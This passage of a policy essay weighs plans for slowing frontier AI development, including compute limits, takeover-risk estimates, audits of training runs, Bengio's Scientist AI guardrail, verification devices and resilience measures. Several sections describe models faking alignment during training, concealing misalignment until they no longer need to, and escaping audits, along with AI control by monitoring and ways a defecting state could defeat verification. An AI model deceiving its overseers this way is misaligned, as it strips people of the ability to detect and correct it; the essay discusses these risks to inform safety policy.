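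This insurance also has to exist before anyone needs it. Chatham House thinks durable international rules for AI may emerge only in a crisis, when doing nothing has become clearly worse than cooperating. Inspectors can't invent and install their equipment during the crisis. Christiano would slow down now, partly to gain time to build the security and governance that would allow a sharper slowdown later.

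Opponents of a pause have their own version of the objection about racing, which is that governments able to stop AI development may do so when it isn't necessary. In the example above, someone who thinks a needless pause would be as bad as a 20% risk of catastrophe should reject the option if it raises the chance of such a pause by more than 15 percentage points. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence and signed the employees' statement, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Clear rules about who may use the tools, and on what evidence, would make the tools more acceptable to people who hope never to use them.

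Supporters and opponents of a pause can therefore want the same inspection equipment for opposite reasons. They will disagree about when to use it, but they don't have to settle that before paying for it.

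## What the insurance plans contain

No insurance plan covers every way a pause could fail. Inspection equipment, for example, is useless if governments never agree on anything to inspect. Some plans suit a world with no international deal, and others suit a world where a deal comes late or collapses. A few address the possibility that someone builds dangerous AI with so few chips that inspectors find nothing.

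### Slowing down without an international deal

A government can slow its own AI companies without any other country's consent. In August 2026, a week after AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways the United States could do this. The team had spent most of a week on the ideas and called them tentative. They thought the government could start with the simplest option and impose some limit almost immediately.

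| Option | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop | All compute must serve outside customers | Companies can prepare for a faster restart |
| Compute floors | For example, at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | Growing compute erodes the limit |
| Age rule | Only models at least nine months old may assist AI research | Auditors must recognize AI research when they see it |
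| Risk cap | Each company must keep its assessed risk of catastrophe below a set level | Assessors can be wrong, or give in to pressure |

The temporary stop is easy to enforce because a company could only use its chips to serve customers or leave them idle, so auditors wouldn't have to distinguish safety research from capability research. But safety researchers would lose their compute too, and a company could generate training data in advance and use it when the stop ended. The team would use the stop only until one of the other rules was ready.

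Compute floors would leave 5% of compute for capability research, compared with 50% in Li Gan's scenario of a company at full speed. The team assumes that some safety research would also improve capabilities, adding the equivalent of another 5% of compute. Capability research would then effectively have a fifth of its usual compute, and under the square-root rule it would run at about 45% of its usual speed. If a company's compute doubled every six months, capability research would be back to its original amount of compute in about 14 months. The team therefore wants the government to measure models' capabilities regularly and raise the floors when progress is too fast.

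To keep companies from passing off capability work as safety research, the rule would make them publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that cheated would pay the full cost of work that its competitors could then use. However, a company might keep its newest algorithms out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant. The team suggests starting with a minimum safety share of about 5% and raising it once the publication rules work. Companies would also have to stop training on customers' conversations, because they could otherwise use customer service to collect training data.

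The age rule targets recursive self-improvement. Its nine-month wait is about 20 times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has promised. The longer delay would give outsiders time to find a model's faults before it helped build the next one. This would matter most if progress became very fast. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to object to the rule, because on their view developers would lose little by waiting.

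The team most wants to end up with the risk cap. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would average their estimates. The team guesses this regime could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, and thinks the United States could stay ahead of China at the same time. With three companies, each could run an average risk of roughly 1% a month, and their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months.

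US aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the disaster would be far worse. The cap also depends heavily on the assessors' accuracy. If they estimated the risk at half its true level, all three companies could comply while the total risk over 17 months reached 65%, and most of the cap's benefit would be lost. Nobody has shown that assessors can make such estimates reliably. The evaluation group METR already has employee-level access at Anthropic, but its published report on frontier risks gives no numerical estimate.

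An accurate risk cap would reward companies for things the other rules ignore, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving or choosing a safer design that needs ten times the compute. It would also be easier to abuse than a compute floor, which is the same for everyone and simple to check. A hostile government could pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked.

All four options have the same time limit. If China caught up in about a year, as the team expects, a US-only slowdown could last about that long before the government had to choose between speeding up and losing its lead. The options also require an administration willing to use them. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that in September Daniel Kokotajlo asked a Senate subcommittee for a simpler version, which would cut the share of compute spent on AI research from about half to roughly 10%. Companies could try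 a small safety floor now, without waiting for Congress.

### Plans B, C and D

The AI Futures Project took the letters for its plans from Greenblatt, who sorted his plans by how much political will each needed. His Plan B gives safety work one to three years, Plan C gives it two to nine months, and Plan D leaves it to a small team with little compute inside a company. *AI 2040* keeps the letters but defines the plans by what the United States does about China.

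- **Plan D** is the race. Companies automate AI research as fast as they can and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety.
- **Plan C** burns some of the lead. The leading company slows down to work on safety, but not by enough for China to overtake it. A version called C+ adds domestic regulation, such as the four options above.
- **Plan B** also slows down at home, but tries to preserve the lead by sabotaging Chinese AI, either with cyberattacks or physically.

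Eli Lifland estimated how each would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. He has little confidence in the exact figures. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the authors gave.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of a takeover | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds that this plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
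| C+ | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D but does 15 percentage points better. Lifland must therefore expect most of the gain to come from how hard the leading company works on safety, which its managers could change without a new law. The authors disagree widely about how much this would achieve. Hamamoto reports estimates of the chance of a takeover under Plan C from about 20% (Greenblatt) to about 70% (Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the plan's lead author).

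Plan B is poor insurance because it does only five points better than C+ and could start a war. The authors also fear that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. Even a successful attack would make it much harder to negotiate a pause later.

In the short scenarios that go with these plans, the United States first tries to negotiate. According to 80,000 Hours, the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Better inspection equipment could therefore make Plans B, C and D less likely, as well as help enforce a deal.

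### Alignment work on today's models

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely future, so people may end up relying on insurance that needs no government decision. Anthropic has outlined one approach, in which researchers audit a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If they find signs of misalignment, such as the model only pretending to go along with its training, they make a quick guess at the cause, rewind the training to an earlier point and try again. They continue until the model seems well aligned, or until they have failed so often that they need a different plan.

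Developers can start using this procedure on existing models, but every new attempt adds another chance that a misaligned model will pass. Suppose that one attempt in five produces an aligned model, and that the audit passes every aligned model and catches 90% of the others. The first model to pass would have a 29% chance of being misaligned. An audit that caught 99% would lower that to 4%. Improving the audit therefore helps much more than making additional attempts.

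Nobody knows how many misaligned models an audit misses, because the missed ones appear to be aligned. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a capable model might notice it was misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needed to. Automated research can make audits cheaper, but the AI agents doing the research can only work on faults that somebody can measure. Developers also study how to contain AI they don't trust. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes methods such as monitoring the AI's actions and limiting its access.

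### An AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio hopes to avoid part of the problem by building AI that has no goals of its own. His "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate competing theories to explain the data and weight each theory by how well the data support it. The other would combine the theories' predictions to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

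A Scientist AI could suggest experiments, including alignment experiments, without carrying them out. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating, before each action, the chance that the action would cause serious harm. Software would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit.

The limit would have to be extremely strict. An agent that took 10,000 actions a day, each with a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, would have about a 31% chance of causing one within a year. Most actions would carry much less risk, but the guardrail would still need to estimate very small probabilities accurately. It would also have to predict harm from a plan whose steps each looked harmless on their own.

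Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle than the technical difficulty, because customers pay for agents that do things for them. A programmer could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and having software carry out the answer. Scientist AI therefore protects only people who choose to use it as Bengio intends. It is also a research program, so a company could not adopt it in a crisis next year. Training a version as capable as the best agents would probably violate a strict pause.

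### Preparing for attacks and accidents

Other plans accept that some AI systems will do harm and try to limit the damage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made 23 recommendations to prepare the United States for automated AI research. It found good evidence that companies are moving toward full automation, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It was also unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

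The recommendations therefore had to be worth adopting even if the danger turned out to be small. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list five tests. A measure should target only serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, cost little or bring other benefits, avoid penalizing cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

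| Area | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Incident reports that cover models used only inside a company |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body |
| Risk management | 1 | Thresholds that would trigger a shift of compute away from dangerous research |
| Verification | 6 | A data center built so that outsiders can check what it runs |
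| Resilience | 2 | Repairing software and preparing for pandemics |
| Extending the US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Joint work with China on guidelines and verification |

For cybersecurity, the Institute for Progress proposes Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to give AI tools and free compute to the people who defend critical infrastructure, so they can find and repair flaws in open-source code before attackers find them. A second project would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. It aims to finish the most important software libraries before 2030.

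Chinese models and models with public weights have trailed the frontier by about eight months, and AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months. By that measure, a defender with the newest model has about three times the ability of an attacker whose model is eight months old. Defenders lose this advantage if attackers steal the newest weights, or if the owners of vulnerable systems take longer than eight months to install fixes. A pause would give those owners more time, as long as attackers' models also stopped improving.

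Biological defenses are harder, because an attack can be cheaper and faster than the response. An attacker mostly needs knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment in buildings. The Institute for Progress wants companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. It proposes spending $80 million a year to look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travelers and patients. It also proposes stockpiling respirators, keeping vaccine and drug factories ready to start quickly, and testing ways to clean indoor air, such as far-ultraviolet lamps. Screening could help within months of a new law, but factories and better ventilation would take years. All of these measures would also help against a natural pandemic.

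To prevent accidents, the government could build a highly secure data center for testing dangerous models and storing their weights. The research organization RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full version $277 million to $345 million. Even $345 million is about 0.05% of what the four largest cloud companies are spending on capital projects this year. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in would have been safer in such a center, but it would help only if companies agreed to use it.

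The seven recommendations for extending the US lead are harder to count as insurance for a pause. The Institute for Progress thinks tighter chip controls, together with measures against theft and copying, might widen the lead from about eight months to more than two years. The United States could then slow down on its own for much longer. But the recommendations also include building power plants and data centers faster. If a pause began and later broke down, that construction would have added to the compute overhang. Rivals might also see the recommendations as preparation for winning the race.

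Europe has fewer frontier companies to regulate, so more of what it can do is build resilience. *AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, identifies 20 policies for Europe after considering five possible futures: AI progress stalls, a few companies dominate the market, the United States and China race, countries cooperate, or AI begins to improve itself. Policies that work in all five don't depend on a correct forecast, but they are unlikely to be the best response to any one future.

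### When a pause comes late or breaks

A government that decides on a pause during a crisis will have to use whatever tools already exist. The AI Futures Project expects that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. If engineers had already designed equipment that lets existing data centers run models but not train them, AI services could stay on while inspectors moved in.

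By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology. The Institute for Progress wants a consortium of government, companies and donors to speed up the work. Access to hardware is a major obstacle, since one rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million and a good test cluster would cost tens of millions. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams signed mock agreements about how to use small clusters, and could win money by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. This would expose weaknesses that the designers might miss. The technology may still need a year or two of work, so it would not be ready for a crisis next spring.

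Legal powers also take time to prepare. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use export controls, a tool designed for foreign trade, to take Anthropic's models out of service. The AI Futures Project notes that an agency might need a new act of Congress to compel audits. It recommends choosing the auditors and agreeing on their access in advance. A law could, for example, let the president halt specified training runs for 90 days after a defined kind of incident and require a vote in Congress for any extension. Without the time limit, a government could use an emergency to gain lasting control over the companies.

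Preparing for a pause to break is harder, since the countries may no longer be cooperating. Lifland guesses that a deal would have a 35 to 40% chance of dissolving or losing much of its force within five years, or 8 to 10% per year. Anything that requires both sides' consent, such as inspections, could end the same day as the deal.

Switches that destroy chips are meant to work without a country's consent, but a country planning to leave the agreement could prepare for them. Tom Davidson warns in the Forethought essay that it might secretly disable the switches and fly in troops to guard its data centers. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for flaws in the verification equipment. Davidson wants developers everywhere to build safeguards against this use into their models, but a country that broke the agreement could train the safeguards away. A pause that started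 today would face much weaker attackers, because expert-level AI systems would not exist yet.

Software repairs, stockpiles and published safety research are less ambitious than a switch that can destroy a data center, but they would all survive the end of a deal because nobody can withdraw them by leaving a treaty.

### If a new method needs few chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI than today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he points to the human brain as proof that a far more efficient way of learning exists. He expects the new method to need "frighteningly little training compute", so he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could probably use it once it was known. This makes him pessimistic about attempts to delay or govern superintelligence.

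Chip controls would not help, as a rough calculation shows. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, 20 years of life take about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is a little less than Matthew Barnett's brain-based estimate and below the draft treaty's limit. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s could perform that many in about 15 days, and the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep could do so in two and a half years.

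An efficient method might still benefit from more chips. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that scaling up took most of the five years between the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the release of ChatGPT. The largest companies already have the computing power to put a new method to full use almost at once. Alexander concludes that waiting for a breakthrough won't buy much time. But the need to scale up also gives governments a reason to keep chip controls, which would at least slow that step.

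Other researchers reply to Byrnes that big leaps using far less compute than the frontier have been rare, and that compute has driven most progress. Language models' achievements in mathematics in 2026 also make it harder to believe that they are close to their limits. But their success doesn't rule out a method that needs far less compute, and it may bring one closer, because AI systems can now help look for one. A pause on large training runs would not stop researchers from trying ideas on small models.

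The available insurance plans offer limited protection. Governments could restrict the publication of promising methods, but this would seriously harm science and free speech, and they would first have to recognize which methods were promising. Researchers can work out how to align a brain-like AI before anyone builds one, as Byrnes is trying to do. Defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics would also help against an AI system built by a small group, though probably not for long if it were a superintelligence.

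### Raising human intelligence

Some supporters of a long pause, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, hope to use the time to make people more intelligent. If alignment is too hard for today's researchers, smarter ones might solve it. The most promising method is probably genetically selecting or editing embryos. Optimists expect a gain of at least two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, in the first generation.

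A gain of that size would make people at the top of the range far more common. About one person in 30,000 is four standard deviations above the average. Among people whose average was two standard deviations higher, about one in 44 would reach that level, or about 700 times as many. These people would not necessarily be wiser or choose to work on alignment, and some might speed up AI development instead.

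Even optimists think embryo editing may take a couple of decades to develop. If it became safe and legal in 10 to 20 years, and the children needed another 20 to 25 to grow up and train as scientists, they would start work 30 to 45 years from now. Many countries would first have to lift their bans on inherited gene editing. A pause with a 10% yearly risk of collapse would have only a 2.5% chance of lasting 35 years, compared with 70% if the yearly risk were 1%.

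Enhancing adults would be much faster if it worked. But editing genes throughout an adult brain would need major breakthroughs, and one researcher who once laid out a plan for it now considers the plan far too optimistic. Brain-computer implants may help people with paralysis communicate, but there is little evidence that they could make healthy people much better at research. Unless one of these approaches improves dramatically, enhancement can't help in a race or a short pause.

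### The plans in four possible futures

In the table, a short pause lasts about a year and ends on schedule. A broken pause collapses without warning after several years, and a long one lasts for decades.

| Plan | No pause | Short pause | Broken pause | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors, age rule or risk cap | Could gain about a year | Could slow the restart | Could slow one country's restart | Little use until training resumes |
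| Leading company spends its lead on safety (Plan C) | Helps, by a disputed amount | Helps after the restart | Helps if a careful company still leads | Not needed |
| Sabotage of rivals (Plan B) | Might gain a year or two, but risks war | Could end the pause | Risks war with more chips at stake | Could end the pause |
| Audits and alignment of existing models | Helps with faults that people can detect | Helps, with more time for research | Earlier results help if new models are similar | Helps, but progress slows |
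| Scientist AI | Helps if developers adopt it | Probably too little time to build it | Helps if a version is ready | Time for theory, but large versions need permission to train |
| Defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics | Helps | Helps, with more time to install them | Keeps working without a deal | Helps against existing models |
| Verification devices and emergency powers | Make a later pause possible | Allow a quick start | Might help to restore the pause | Essential |
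| Preparation for a method that needs few chips | Helps if such a method appears | Helps, with more time for research | Helps if such a method appears | More important each year |
| Raising human intelligence | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow | Might help after 30 to 45 years |
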